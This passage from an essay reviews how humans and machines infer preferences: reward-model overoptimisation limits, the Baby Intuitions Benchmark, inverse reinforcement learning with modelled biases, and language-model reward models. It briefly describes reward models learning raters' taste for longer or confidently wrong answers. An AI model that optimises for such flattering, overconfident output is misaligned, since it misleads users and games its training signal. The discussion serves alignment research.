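where σ is how widely the true rewards of possible responses vary, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given request. K is how far the system may move from its original behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Collette and colleagues used for belief updates. If K is large and pM is 1,000, the limit is about 3.7σ. Doubling it would take a pM of 10¹². The formula also suggests how hard to optimise, since K should grow only about as fast as ln(pM). In experiments with a large model as the judge, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in performance.

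People who choose for others rarely optimise this hard. For example, someone ordering for a friend who is running late has only one menu to choose from, and the friend can say so if she dislikes the choice.

### What infants and machines need to see

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts infant experiments so that they can also test machines. In its version of Woodward's task, eight short videos show a simple shape moving to the same one of two objects. A model passes if it then rates the shape moving to the other object as more surprising than the shape moving to the same object in a new place.

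The researchers provided 28,000 practice episodes and trained three neural networks on most of them. On the preference task, where guessing would score 50%, the networks scored 48%, 48% and 26%. The first two mostly predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. The third learned that the shape preferred a place, one of the two possibilities that three-month-olds seem to leave open. All three networks predicted efficient paths well, but the first two predicted them even for a shape that had been taking pointless detours.

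Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, then gave the tasks to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object, and when it took an inefficient path after taking efficient ones. The first result was fairly weak, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.049 in two experiments. The infants also showed no sign of linking a preference to one particular shape, or of expecting a shape to change its goal when something blocked the object it preferred. The benchmark therefore tests machines for some expectations that these infants did not show.

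The amount of training is also hard to compare fairly. The infants saw eight videos before each test, but they had been watching people for 11 months, and nobody knows how much of their ability was innate. Gandhi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether infants would benefit from the machines' practice episodes.

The networks' failures also don't show what current systems can do. By 2022, Hein and Diepold's *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* had reported a video transformer that matched infants more closely, though it still made errors. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead used a model that makes explicit inferences about other agents' minds. GPT-4o later ranked the choices in Jern's candy task, which was designed for adults, much as people had.

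### Self-models, mistakes and borrowed tastes

Machines can use simulation too. To judge whether a driver has a particular reward, the methods for learning from demonstrations compute how the machine would act with that reward. In Abbeel and Ng's method, the same planning algorithm also decides how the machine will drive. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of simulation, but the machine's planner lacks human biases. The irrelevant number that makes a shopper overpay for wine may also sway a human observer, whereas a method with an exact planner will treat her error as a preference unless someone programs it to account for the bias.

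Standard machine methods mostly treat mistakes as random slips, which are rarer the worse their consequences. People also recognise mistakes caused by poor planning, as Alanqary's participants did, but a machine with a suitable model of limited planning came close to their judgements.

A human observer's own preferences influence her first guess about another person's preferences, and may later shift towards them. A machine in an assistance game starts without personal tastes, such as a liking for coffee, and doesn't acquire them. But machine methods can pick up preferences from other sources, such as the people who rate a model's answers. Raters may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one even when it is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. A reward model trained on their judgements will learn these tendencies, which the system's users may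 not share.

### Giving machines human assumptions

Skalse and Abate point out that the true relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard choice rules. This is more worrying because they also prove that a tiny error in the rule can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve the rule. Researchers can add known biases by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or have the machine learn from data how people choose.

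Adding biases to a machine's model of a person by hand can help it learn more from her behaviour, as well as prevent errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with two rewards within reach. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers. A machine that models her as an optimist can therefore learn more from her than from the rational person. But if it models her as rational, it may infer that she doesn't mind falling in.

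*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines the second approach, in which a machine learns people's biases instead of assuming them. This is more flexible, because nobody has to list the biases in advance. But the machine still needs something besides behaviour, such as tasks with a known reward or an assumption that people are roughly rational.

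Language models offer a third way. A reward model is often a language model with an added output for the score, so it starts with whatever the language model has learned about people from their writing. This may be the closest machines have come to starting with human assumptions. Some researchers go further and replace the human judge with a model. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that handles both images and text compares a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task.

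The system could also learn people's mistakes about each other, or the model's mistakes about people. GPT-4o, for example, overestimates how much people choose gambles by their average payoff. A machine with the same bias could mistake ordinary caution for a dislike of money.

### Does the human case show that machines can learn values?

There is a good case for optimism about machines learning human values. People infer what others want from very little evidence, starting from assumptions simple enough for an infant to use. They do this without solving the identifiability problem in general, so a machine with similar assumptions might be able to do the same. Christiano's backflip experiment suggests that even a crude choice rule can be enough when the task is narrow and people keep giving feedback.

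A sceptic would answer that people's inferences about values depend mostly on these assumptions, and that people can rely on them because they are interpreting other humans. Armstrong's argument implies that the same assumptions could be very complicated to write down for a machine that doesn't work the way a human mind does. Language models weaken this objection, since they reproduce many human judgements without anyone having written the assumptions down. They don't remove it, because a machine that agrees with people about what someone wants may share their errors.

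The optimists' case is strongest for everyday prediction and help, where the options are familiar and the person can object. It is much weaker for a system that searches through options no one has ever chosen between, because people have never shown that they can infer values accurately in such cases.
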